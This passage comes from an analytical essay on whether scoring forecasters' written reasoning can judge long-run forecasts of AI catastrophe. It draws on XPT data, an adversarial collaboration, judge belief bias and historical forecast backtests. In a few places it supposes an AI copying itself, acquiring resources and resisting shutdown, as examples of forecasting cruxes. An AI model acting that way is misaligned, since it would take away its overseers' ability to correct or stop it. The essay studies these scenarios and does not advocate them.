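The last column may explain how people can rate evidence by their beliefs and still respond to it sensibly. A judge who starts at 1% is almost certain that the argument for high risk is flawed, yet nearly triples the probability of high risk after reading it. This increase is correct because an argument is three times as likely to reach this conclusion if the risk really is high.

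Treating such ratings as new evidence is a mistake. After reading one argument for each side, the judge who started at 1% should still be at 1%, because the two arguments cancel out. If the judge then lowers the estimate because the argument for low risk seems much more likely to be sound, the judge has counted the prior twice. A government that combines its own estimate with the ratings of like-minded judges would make the same mistake.

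Judges can also check an argument for errors. Suppose a careful check finds a mistake in 80% of flawed arguments and never finds one in a sound argument. If it finds none, the odds that the argument is sound rise fivefold. For an argument that the risk is high, the sceptical judge's rating rises from 2% to 9%, and the other judge's rises from 50% to 83%. Their ratings are still far apart after the same check. To bring the sceptical judge's rating to 50%, the check would have to catch 98% of flawed arguments.

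Koehler's defence depends on how reasonable the judge's prior is. When Tetlock collected experts' political forecasts in the 1980s, those who were at least 80% certain were right only 45% of the time. A judge that overconfident would dismiss many sound arguments while following the formula exactly. A prior of zero is worse, because the formula then gives every argument for high risk a zero chance of being sound. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists experts' estimates of the risk from AI, from 0% for the AI researcher Yann LeCun to almost 100% for Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk. Forecasters have no track record on extinction that could show which of these priors is reasonable.

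### Eighty hours of discussion

Some readers of the XPT results suspected that the two sides had failed to converge because they didn't understand each other's arguments. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports the results.

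The institute recruited 11 sceptics who had put the probability of extinction from AI below 1% in the XPT. Nine were superforecasters, and the institute chose all 11 partly for the quality of their rationales. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well, and they were recommended for their ability to explain their views clearly.

The two groups estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. They debated online and held regular video calls in which opponents had to summarise each other's views.

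Both sides learned to describe each other's arguments well. When asked for the sceptics' best arguments, the concerned group gave nearly the same list as the sceptics did, including the difficulty of killing everyone and the weakness of theories without real examples. The sceptics' account of the concerned position was less complete. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the sceptics had left out the concerned group's argument that avoiding extinction requires many things to go right.

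The forecasts barely moved. The median went from 0.10% to 0.12% among sceptics and from 25% to 20% among concerned participants. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them said they did so because of the policy response to AI rather than the sceptics' arguments.

The two groups' final medians differed by a factor of more than 160, even though the organisers had looked for good rationales in one group and clear explanations in the other. Some misunderstandings may have remained, and 22 people are a small sample.

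Participants also looked for cruxes, questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their forecasts for 2100. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues calculate that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents' forecasts from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

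The sceptics could not have expected to change their estimates much. If someone who puts the risk at 0.1% thinks there is more than a 10% chance of learning something that would raise their estimate to 1%, it should already be above 0.1%. Beliefs may also affect how people interpret the answer to a crux. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of an AI that resists being shut down. A concerned participant might imagine an AI defying powerful governments, while a sceptic might imagine something harmless that only technically meets the definition.

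People who work with their opponents often change their beliefs only a little. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed researchers who had taken part in these collaborations. About 34% reported that beliefs had changed and 24% that they had not, while 41% gave more complicated answers, such as that each theory had evolved a bit.

### Disagreement about what counts as a good argument

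The concerned group gave more weight to multi-step theoretical arguments, while the sceptics doubted that such arguments helped much in predicting the future. In the comments on the institute's summary, one reader asked whether the concerned group trusts long arguments in general or only about AI, which might be special pleading. Another replied that people who expect a break with the past have to rely on theory because they have no precedents. A third accepted this but thought long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong, whatever the reason for using them.

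This affects the design of a reasoning score as well as the choice of judges. Scoring rules that penalise long chains of theory will favour the sceptics before anyone has read a rationale, while rules that penalise relying on past frequencies when something unprecedented may happen will favour the concerned group. Even judges who set aside their own beliefs could then reproduce the beliefs of whoever wrote the rules.

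Choosing judges for their knowledge doesn't produce a neutral panel either. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Field's survey of AI experts, found that those least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned about it. The experts fell into two camps, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and one that sees it as an uncontrollable agent. Learning the arguments may make experts more worried, or worried experts may be more likely to seek out the arguments. In either case, a panel of people who know the safety literature will probably be more worried than AI experts in general.

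Members of the public can change their minds much faster than the participants in the adversarial collaboration did. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard event with a talk on AI risk and a two-sided conversation. The median estimate of the existential risk from advanced AI "developed unimpeded" rose from 50% to 70%. The audience's median odds therefore more than doubled, while the median sceptic's odds in the adversarial collaboration rose by a fifth over eight weeks.

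People who already knew more about the subject changed their estimates less, perhaps because they had firmer views or had heard the arguments before. The correlation between familiarity and the size of the change was −0.38. The size of the change doesn't measure the quality of the arguments, because a good speaker might have persuaded people with bad arguments. People who choose to attend an event about AI risk may also be easier to persuade than the general public.

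Essay contests award prizes based on such reactions. In 2023 Open Philanthropy held its AI Worldviews Contest, in which a panel of its staff judged essays by how much they informed the panel's thinking. This is better than rewarding agreement, since judges learn little from an essay that repeats what they already believe. But an essay's effect still depends on the judges' prior beliefs. In the earlier example, the same argument raises one judge's estimate from 50% to 75% and another's from 1% to 2.9%. A panel with different priors might have reasoned just as well and awarded the prizes differently.

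### Reducing the influence of judges' beliefs

The easiest remedy is to hide the forecaster's probability so that judges don't react to the number, but the conclusion of a rationale about engineered pathogens and self-replicating nanobots is fairly obvious without it. Hiding the probability also prevents judges from checking whether it matches the rationale, and in the tournament data that match was a useful sign of accuracy.

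Organisers could instead show judges the steps of an argument before its conclusion. Lambell, Evans and Handley note in *Belief bias, logical reasoning and presentation order on the syllogistic evaluation task* that in the 1983 experiments, belief had more influence on people who referred to the conclusion first, while those who began with the premises reasoned more logically. This association doesn't prove that changing the order would help, because careful people may prefer to start with the premises.

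An organiser could measure the bias by writing two versions of a rationale that use the same method but reach opposite conclusions, and randomly assigning judges to read one or the other. This would work for a rationale based on a survey or a base rate, where the organiser can change the numbers, but it would work badly for a causal argument. If a rationale explains why an AI would resist being switched off, and the organiser changes the last line to "so the risk is low", the conclusion no longer follows from the reasoning.

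A large gap between the ratings of the two versions would show that priors affect the ratings, but not that the judges are irrational. The judge who starts at 1% in the example would give one version 2% and the other 66% even when reasoning perfectly.

Another option is a panel with equal numbers of sceptics and concerned people, but it is hard to decide what counts as balanced. If one judge from each camp holds that camp's final median from the adversarial collaboration (0.12% for sceptics and 20% for concerned people), the formula gives an average rating of 14% for an argument that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 and 64% for an argument that it won't. The panel still favours one conclusion because both camps think a catastrophe is unlikely. Adding judges who are nearly certain of catastrophe would even out the ratings, but it would also treat 50% as the neutral starting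 point, which is itself a controversial view about AI.

Priors cause much less trouble when judges compare arguments for the same conclusion. In the example, the odds that an argument for high risk is sound are

2h × L,

where L is how much the judge's check of the argument raises or lowers the odds. If two arguments for high risk get L values of 5 and 2, every judge whose prior is above zero should prefer the first. A government could therefore use a panel to find the best rationale for 3% and the best rationale for 0.38%. The panel's ratings would be much less useful for choosing between those two.

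An organiser could also ask judges for their priors and use the formula to remove the effect of those priors from the ratings. Suppose a judge with a prior of 1% gives an argument for high risk a 9% chance of being sound, which is odds of about 0.1. Dividing by 2h, or 0.02, gives an L of about 5, the same as for a judge with a prior of 50% who rates it 83%. Real judges don't follow the formula this closely, but the organiser could estimate how strongly their ratings depend on their priors and adjust the scores.

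Judges could also score each step of an argument separately. Koehler found that scientists' beliefs affected their general judgements of a study's quality more than their answers to specific questions, such as whether it had randomised properly. But beliefs about the conclusion can still affect ratings of the steps. Because the probabilities of the steps multiply, a judge who gives catastrophe a 1% chance must give at least one step of a three-step argument a probability below 22%. The judge may have a good reason to doubt that step, or may have rated it low only to match their belief about catastrophe.

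Giving each step of an argument to a different judge would make it harder for judges' beliefs about the conclusion to affect their ratings. Someone who knows about military planning can judge, without seeing the rest of the argument, whether armed forces are likely to give AI more control over weapons. Another person would still have to check how the steps fit together, and that person would see the conclusion.

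Organisers could test all of these remedies without waiting for any forecast to resolve. They could insert factual and logical errors into rationales on both sides, randomly assign judges to different procedures, and count how many errors the judges find. Under a good procedure, sceptical and concerned judges would find about the same errors, whichever side's rationales contained them.

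## Whether habits that help on short questions mislead about unprecedented long-run risks

Judges who find errors equally well on both sides still have to decide which habits of reasoning deserve credit. Karvetski and colleagues decided by checking which habits were associated with accurate forecasts on questions that stayed open for weeks or months. Some of these habits may not help a forecast about 2100, and a few could make it worse.

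### Patterns whose meaning may depend on the horizon

The table shows five patterns that seem especially likely to work differently over long periods. A positive weight raises the reasoning score.

| Pattern | What the software looks for | Weight, single forecasts | Weight, forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | The forecaster takes account of the time left before the question resolves | +0.001 | +0.032 |
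| Inside view | The forecaster analyses only the current case and ignores precedents | None | −0.027 |
| Speculative terms | The forecaster speculates using words like "could" or "might" | −0.007 | −0.008 |
| Abstract reasoning | The forecaster explains why more than how, or reasons about distant things | −0.003 | −0.010 |
| Causal reasoning | The forecaster bases the forecast on a current or future cause | −0.003 | −0.010 |

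A forecaster who writes that diplomats "could" or "might" meet next month may not have checked whether anyone has scheduled a meeting. But nobody can look up what AI will be able to do in 2060, so a careful writer has to discuss what it might do. Writing "will" instead counts as extreme confidence, which has a weight of −0.019 for single forecasts.

This penalty probably affects forecasters who think the risk from AI is high more than it affects sceptics. In the XPT, the first group listed weapons that an AI might use, while sceptics could point to things that already exist, such as the population of the Sahara.

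The definition of abstract reasoning includes anything "distal", meaning far away in time or space, so a rationale about 2100 may lose points for its subject alone. The older word-counting software also gave words about the future a negative weight in both of its formulas. If the same person's rationales score lower for 2100 than for next year, researchers can't conclude that the person reasoned less carefully about 2100.

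These effects could be large enough to matter. Suppose a forecaster's rationales are one standard deviation above average on the last four patterns in the table and one below average on timing. The formula for forecasters then lowers their predicted accuracy by

0.027 + 0.008 + 0.010 + 0.010 + 0.032 = 0.087

standard deviations. Across the whole top third of reasoning scores in the tournament, forecasters' accuracy rose by only 0.08. Writing about a distant subject could therefore cost someone as many points as separated good forecasters from the best ones.

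The penalty for the inside view is easier to defend because it applies only to people who ignore precedents. It probably wouldn't apply to someone who considers the fate of the Neanderthals and the history of electricity, explains why neither is much like AI, and then relies on a causal argument. But it probably also wouldn't apply to someone who cites either precedent without asking whether it fits. Failing to check the fit matters little when good precedents are plentiful, but for human extinction caused by AI, the choice of precedent can move the estimated probability from almost zero to almost 100%.

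### Methods too rare to test

Before calculating the weights, Karvetski and colleagues dropped ten patterns that appeared in fewer than 1% of rationales. One, which they call "Fermi Breakdown", was splitting a problem into parts, estimating each and combining the results. Another was sensitivity analysis, which tests how much an answer changes when its assumptions do. Two others were stating how confident one is in each part of an argument and assessing whether a source is reliable.

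These methods are among the most useful things a rationale about 2100 could contain. Forecasters had little reason to use them for questions about next month, and half of the rationales were no longer than 35 words. As a result, someone who estimates the chance of extinction by multiplying the chances of three earlier steps gets no points for doing so under the formulas, and may lose points for using the word "could".

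The data don't show that these methods would help, either. The two estimates of pandemic risk from influenza research that differed by a factor of more than ten million were both worked out step by step.

Three other patterns were common enough to test but received no weight in either formula: considering several scenarios, thinking about how people would respond to an action, and mentioning rare events that would greatly change the outcome. A rare event is unlikely to happen within a few weeks, so forecasters lose little by ignoring it, but over decades such events may account for most of the risk.

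### How small risks add up

Suppose a government has a 2% chance of falling in any quarter, whatever happened before. The chance that it falls within n quarters is

1 − 0.98ⁿ.

The table gives the expected Brier scores of three hypothetical forecasters. The first says 2% whatever the deadline, the second always says 10%, and the third uses the formula.

| Deadline | True chance | Always says 2% | Always says 10% | Uses the formula |
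|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2% | 0.0196 | 0.0260 | 0.0196 |
| 1 year | 8% | 0.075 | 0.072 | 0.072 |
| 5 years | 33% | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| 20 years | 80% | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.16 |

On the three-month question, 2% is the best possible answer. A tournament of such questions would favour people who write that little time is left for anything to change. By one year, the forecaster who always says 10% is slightly ahead of the one who always says 2%. Over twenty years, both do very badly, and a forecaster who adds up the risk over time does much better.

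The third forecaster also pays attention to time, so doing that isn't the mistake. By the software's definition, "twenty years is long enough for most governments to fall" should earn the same credit for timing as "only ten days are left". But the second kind of statement suits questions that last a few weeks, so the tournament provides little evidence about whether people who make the first kind are accurate.

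Adding up a constant risk can also mislead. Suppose you think a government is equally likely to have a 2% chance of falling each quarter or to be secure enough never to fall. You should give it a 1% chance of falling within three months and a 40% chance within twenty years. Over three months, it hardly matters which kind of government it is, because the right answer is either 2% or zero. Over twenty years, the right answer is either 80% or zero, so a forecaster gains much more from understanding what keeps the government in power.

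Both the superforecasters and the experts in the XPT expected nearly all the risk of extinction from AI to come after 2030. If the superforecasters' 0.38% by 2100 were spread evenly over the years, about 0.04% would fall before 2030, but they gave only 0.0001%. An even spread of the experts' 3% would put about 0.3% before 2030, but they gave 0.02%. Expecting the risk to come later depends on a causal account of how AI will change, because counting past extinctions can't support it. Readers comparing the forecasts for 2100 therefore have to judge such accounts.

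### The first resolved questions from the XPT

The 38 XPT questions that had resolved by mid-2025 allow a test of forecasts up to three years ahead. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups underestimated progress in AI. The table shows the probabilities they gave in 2022 to the results that AI systems later achieved.

| Test of AI | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
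|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts gave each of the four results two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the results were independent, together they would favour the experts' view of AI progress by about 65 to 1. But all four depend on how fast the same kind of AI improved, so they may provide little more evidence than a single result, which would favour the experts by about 3 to 1.

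On climate technology, forecasters made the opposite mistake. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median forecasts were $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 320,000 and experts 600,000.

In both fields, the experts expected more change than the superforecasters, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology. A reader who learned from the AI results to trust rationales that predict rapid change would have been badly misled about carbon capture. The value of a habit may therefore depend as much on the subject as on the time horizon.

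Neither individual superforecasters nor individual experts beat simple rules that predicted no change or a continuation of current trends. Both groups did far better than members of the public, so their skill was real. But many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, and simple rules do well on those. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that this median beat the no-change rule, but not that it beat the trend rule.

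Someone could earn a good accuracy score over a few years by writing that things will probably stay as they are. The same rule gives human extinction a probability of zero. That forecast has been right every year so far, and it would keep being right until the year extinction happened.

The correlations between participants' short-run accuracy and their risk estimates for 2100 were all close to zero. If the habits that make people accurate in the short run also led them to dismiss long-run risks, the most accurate participants should have given lower estimates. The result is mildly reassuring for anyone who wants to use reasoning scores, because it suggests that those habits don't push estimates up or down. But the most and least accurate groups differed in accuracy by only 0.18 standard deviations, so a real link could easily have gone unnoticed.

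### More recent forecasts of AI progress

Forecasters have continued to underestimate AI. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Some of the forecasts came from a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute, which Todd had joined in August 2025.

| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
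| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task, in human working time, that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
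| AI solving a major open problem in mathematics | Median AI researcher: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd was more optimistic about AI than most of the panel but was still far off on both tests. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts did somewhat better. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) calls AI a "forecasting anomaly", a field where methods that work elsewhere seem to fail. AI systems now match or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but both underestimate AI progress. In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, famous unsolved problems in mathematics, by the end of the year. In September, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of them, which its AI agents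 had found.

A single 5% forecast that comes true isn't evidence of bad forecasting, since about one in twenty such forecasts should come true. Alexander notes that some experts don't think there is a problem. But the misses are mostly in the same direction and have continued for several years, which is hard to explain by luck. They are also connected, because one mistaken belief about the speed of progress can cause a dozen of them.

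Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* finds that the median forecasts in one survey, unlike those of some other groups, were close on most tests. For FrontierMath, the median forecast was 40% and the actual score was 40.7%. The largest error was on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where the forecast was 20 percentage points too low. These forecasts covered only 2025, so a mistaken growth rate had little time to build up into a large error.

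### Did the outside view fail?

Superforecasters are known for starting with the outside view, and they did worst on AI. This suggests that the outside view fails for new technology. If so, reasoning scores that penalise the inside view would favour the wrong rationales for forecasts about 2100.

"Outside view" originally meant only the use of base rates, but people now use the term for several other methods. Kokotajlo (2021), in *Taboo "Outside View"*, lists some of them, including extending a trend, deferring to experts or the crowd, correcting for a suspected bias, and distrusting claims that sound like science fiction. Kokotajlo guesses that only about 20% of uses of the term involve a set of similar cases, and worries that people trust the other methods too much because that one has a good record.

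The Mathematical Olympiad question shows why this matters. In 2022, a forecaster could have made any of these arguments.

- No AI has ever won a gold medal, so one is unlikely to win soon.
- A gold medal by 2025 sounds like science fiction.
- AI's scores on mathematics tests have risen quickly and will probably keep rising.

All three could pass as the outside view, but only the last points towards what happened. Software using Karvetski and colleagues' definition could classify both the first and the last as considering the past, even though they support opposite forecasts.

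Extending trends has a fairly good record on these questions, and individual XPT participants couldn't beat it. Todd's early forecasts were too low mainly because it was unclear at the start of 2025 whether the faster progress since 2024 would last. Todd often forecast a figure halfway between the faster trend and the older, slower one, but the faster trend continued. Todd had also expected scores to rise by a similar number of points each year, but on a steady trend, a rise from 2% to 4% is more like a rise from 10% to 20% than one from 10% to 12%. Both mistakes were about how to use past data, and avoiding them wouldn't have required abandoning the outside view.

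Kokotajlo wanted people to stop using the terms "outside view" and "inside view". One reviewer of the essay replied that people also misuse words like "truth" and "entropy", which are still worth keeping. Another commenter uses "outside" for arguments from patterns and "inside" for arguments from mechanisms. This distinction helps describe an argument, but it is too broad for scoring reasoning if some arguments from patterns work on a subject and others don't.

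Detailed arguments from mechanisms have done reasonably well at forecasting AI. *AI 2027*, published in 2025, is a month-by-month scenario of how AI might develop. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), two of its authors estimate that progress on measurable predictions ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which they later revised to about 75%. Progress was therefore slower overall than *AI 2027* predicted, but faster than most forecasters expected. The scenario underestimated revenue, however, giving the largest AI company $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

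One good scenario shows that penalising detailed causal stories on questions about AI could mean discarding some of the better forecasts, though it can't show that such stories usually beat base rates.

### What fast progress says about catastrophe

Even if the superforecasters misjudged the speed of AI progress, they may have been right about the risk of extinction, because speed affects only some of the steps that would have to happen first.

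The superforecasters' median probability of extinction by 2100 was 0.38%, or 1% on the assumption that artificial general intelligence arrives by 2070. Convincing them that AI will advance quickly might therefore multiply their estimate by about 2.6. That would still leave it at a third of the experts' 3%, and the experts' figure would presumably rise too under the same assumption. This comparison of medians is rough, but it suggests that expectations about the speed of AI progress explain less than half of the disagreement, measured as a ratio.

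Faster progress could also make the later steps more dangerous by leaving less time for safety research and regulation. Superforecasters who answered 1% may have imagined a gradual arrival close to 2070, and they may no longer believe that figure if the arrival comes much sooner.

Forecasts about the effects of AI have been more accurate than forecasts about its abilities. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected little effect on total economic output or employment by now. But a rule that always predicts no change would also have predicted the absence of large effects over these 18 months, and such a rule can be accurate until shortly before a large change. This weakens the argument a sceptic could make that the record on effects is more relevant to extinction because extinction would itself be an effect.

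Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, makes a similar distinction about *What 2026 Looks Like*, an earlier scenario by Kokotajlo. Its predictions about technology mostly came true, including chatbots that write out their reasoning and then AI agents, but most of its predictions about politics, geopolitics and culture did not. Nardo argues that methods that worked for predicting AI's abilities, such as taking steady trends seriously, often can't be applied to political change or give wrong answers about it. Whether AI causes a catastrophe will depend partly on politics, so people who predicted its abilities well haven't shown that they can predict a catastrophe.

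Readers of the XPT rationales should therefore check which step each argument relied on. Some sceptics gave low estimates because they thought researchers would need a new approach before AI could become dangerous. The results since 2022 have weakened that argument. Others doubted that any AI could reach every remote settlement, and a gold medal in mathematics barely affects that doubt. Readers couldn't distinguish these two kinds of sceptic from a single reasoning score.

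### How to find out whether a marker reverses

A marker's weight could shrink towards zero as the horizon lengthens, or it could change sign. Readers should ignore a marker that has faded, but they should treat one that has reversed as a warning. Researchers could look for either by scoring rationales on questions of different lengths and estimating

weight at horizon t = b + c × log₂(t / 3 months),

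where b is the weight for three-month questions and c is the change each time the horizon doubles. Suppose timing starts at 0.032 and loses 0.01 with every doubling. Its weight would reach zero at about 2.3 years and be negative after that. These numbers are only an illustration, because nobody has estimated c for any of the sixty patterns.

Other tests could use forecasts on questions that have already resolved. Mentions of timing may predict accuracy only because they tend to accompany low probabilities, which score well when most of the events don't happen. To check, researchers could take forecasts of 5% and see whether the event happened less often when the rationale mentioned timing. If it happened equally often, the mention gave no information beyond the probability itself, and there would be little reason to reward it in a forecast about 2100.

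Researchers could also score what individual XPT participants wrote about the AI and climate questions. If the outside view fails on AI, people who relied on the inside view should have been more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. If they were less accurate about both, the superforecasters' misses on AI probably had another cause. The result would only be suggestive, because there are so few AI questions and they are so closely related.

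The XPT questions due in 2030 will extend the test to horizons of about eight years. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts gave it 9%. To test horizons of several decades, researchers will have to rely on forecasts made long before anyone thought of scoring their reasoning.

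## Testing reasoning scores on forecasts made decades ago

A backtest applies a scoring method to old forecasts that have since resolved. To test reasoning scores this way, researchers would collect forecasts that looked decades ahead and gave reasons. Raters would score the reasons without knowing what happened, and the researchers would calculate how strongly the scores correlate with accuracy. Nobody has measured the validity of reasoning scores at such long horizons.

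No one appears to have published a complete test of this kind. Researchers have graded many old forecasts for accuracy, and a few have tried to work out which ways of thinking produced the accurate ones. But most graders ignored the reasoning, and those who judged it already knew the outcomes.

### How often old forecasts came true

In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, reports that a panel of technologists and futurists judged fewer than half of the forecasts good and timely.

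Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, collected 81 forecasts from five sources of the 1990s, including a think-tank report, a magazine article and a novel. Most were about the year 2020. Ten senior US Army scientists scored the forecasts from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true), and the average was 0.76.

The consultancy Arb Research scored predictions that Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein had made in their nonfiction. Karnofsky asked Arb to study these three because they are famous for their stories, so choosing them doesn't favour people whose predictions came true (*The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, 2022).

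| Forecasts | Years ahead | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Kahn and Wiener, 100 innovations | Up to 33 | About 45% |
| Military technology, 81 forecasts | 20–30 | 76% |
| Mental health care, 18 scenarios | 30 | 72% |
| Asimov, 52 predictions | 30 or more | 44% |
| Clarke, 277 predictions | 30 or more | 47% |
| Heinlein, 60 predictions | 30 or more | 32% |

The figures for the three writers leave out ambiguous cases. The mental health scenarios date from 1981, and Kott and Perconti describe them in their review of earlier work.

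This table is a poor guide to who forecast best, because the graders used different rules. Kott and Perconti counted a technology as available if any developed country had a fully tested system, sold it commercially or used it even experimentally. Another study in their review counted a forecast as correct only if the event happened within 30% of the time horizon on either side of the predicted date. A forecast made in 1990 for 2010 would be correct only if the event happened between 2004 and 2016. Under this rule, 14% of forecasts looking more than ten years ahead were correct.

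Graders can also disagree about the same predictions. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis credited the inventor Ray Kurzweil with 86% accuracy. In 2022 the programmer Dan Luu went through the list Diamandis had cited and put the figure at 7%.

Accuracy also depended on the subject. About 80% of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts about computers and communications were correct, compared with less than half in other fields. Kott and Perconti found a similar gap, with accuracy averaging 0.87 for technologies that handle information and 0.65 for those with physical effects, such as guns and vehicles. These differences could distort a backtest. If people who write about computers also tend to cite more statistics, citing statistics will seem to predict accuracy even if it makes no difference within either field.

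### Nuclear weapons and borders over 25 years

Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) mainly covered forecasts one to five years ahead. Specialists were often no more accurate in their own fields than people from other fields, and they struggled to beat base rates. The better forecasters tended to give reasons on both sides of a question. This finding links written reasoning to accuracy, but only for forecasts a few years ahead.

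Some of the project's questions covered much longer periods, and by 2022 a set of 25-year forecasts could be graded. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) analysed forecasts made by 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Both groups gave the chance that each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, would declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about border changes and secessions. Over 25 years, the change asked about happened in 12% of the nuclear questions and 23% of the border questions.

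The table shows how often forecasts were on the right side of 50%, leaving out forecasts of exactly 50%. The last column shows how often the rule "nothing will change" was right in the same cases.

| Questions and forecasters | Forecasts on the right side | "Nothing will change" |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, specialists | 96% | 92% |
| Nuclear weapons, others | 94% | 94% |
| Borders, specialists | 90% | 87% |
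| Borders, others | 89% | 86% |

The 94% hit rate is less impressive than it sounds because the simple rule did equally well. The nuclear specialists did better than the rule, but specialists on borders had no better Brier scores than other people.

Another measure is the chance that a forecaster gave a higher probability to a country that changed than to one that didn't. For 25-year nuclear forecasts, this was 0.97 for specialists and 0.89 for others. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* suggests that the questions may have been fairly easy. Three countries (India, Pakistan and North Korea) account for all the nuclear changes.

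Tetlock and colleagues quote one rationale from 1997, by a forecaster who worried most about South Asia and North Korea and expected North Korea to have a bomb in five to ten years. India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and North Korea did so in 2006. The rationale looks excellent now, but nobody scored it blind or compared it with the rationales of people who were wrong.

The researchers did measure one aspect of reasoning that can be scored without knowing outcomes. A forecaster who gives a change a 20% chance within five years, and expects the risk to stay constant, should give it 36% within ten years and 67% within 25. Most people who started at 10% or more raised their later estimates too little, and the nuclear specialists came closest to the correct figures. But when Tetlock and colleagues analysed all the forecasts together, the difference between specialists and others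 in how closely they followed this constant-risk formula could easily have been chance (p = 0.31). They also compared groups and didn't report whether more consistent individuals were more accurate. The results suggest that coherent reasoning about time helps accuracy over 25 years, but they are far from an adequate test of that idea.

### Looking for good methods after the fact

Luu compared futurists on a Wikipedia list with some people he remembered making good predictions. The most accurate futurist whose predictions he could score was right 10% of the time. By contrast, the programmer Steve Yegge was right on about half of nine predictions about the software industry, and the economist Bryan Caplan reported winning all 23 of his resolved bets.

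Luu found that the inaccurate futurists often applied one big idea to everything, understood their subjects superficially and learned little from their mistakes. Yegge and the leaders of Microsoft in the 1990s knew their subjects in depth and criticised their own errors. Caplan instead mostly took the safe side of other people's rash bets.

Luu knew the outcomes when he judged the methods, and he acknowledges that choosing the accurate people from memory may have biased the comparison. Most of Yegge's predictions also looked only five to ten years ahead. Even so, one of Luu's conclusions resembles what Karvetski and colleagues found with software. Poor methods are a reliable sign of poor forecasts, but an analysis that looks like good work may still be bad, since someone can add probabilities to a weak argument without thinking any harder about it.

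His results also show why raters need to know the subject. Albright attributes the success of the 1967 computer forecasts to steady trends in capability and cost that were already visible. Luu blames many of Kurzweil's failures on the assumption that exponential trends would continue. When Kurzweil predicted even faster growth in computing, engineers already widely expected that shrinking transistors would soon stop bringing the usual gains in speed. Software that gives credit for extending a trend could score both arguments equally, and a rater would have to know what engineers knew at the time to tell them apart.

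*The Errors, Insights and Lessons of Famous AI Predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014) examined five cases in detail. One was the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, whose leading researchers were far too optimistic in hoping to make significant progress on machine intelligence in a single summer. Another was the work of Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who argued in the 1960s that AI researchers would run into serious difficulties, and who was largely right about the next few decades. A rater who gave most credit for technical expertise would probably have preferred the Dartmouth proposal. But these cases are famous partly because of how they turned out, so they can't show how often crediting expertise would mislead a rater.

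### Turning old claims into questions

Muehlhauser gives examples of how hard old forecasts are to grade. In 1964, forecasters predicted that a central data storage facility "with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. This came true in different decades depending on whether "wide access" means access for thousands, millions or billions of people. Even precise forecasts can be hard to grade. A 1967 forecast gave the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000, but the two available sources had different figures, and one covered only people aged 15 and over.

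Most old forecasts also lack probabilities. Suppose 45% of Kahn and Wiener's innovations arrived on time. If "very likely" meant 90%, their average Brier score was

0.45 × 0.1² + 0.55 × 0.9² = 0.45,

which is much worse than the 0.25 they would have earned by saying 50% every time. Whether their forecasts look poor or terrible therefore depends on what they meant by two words.

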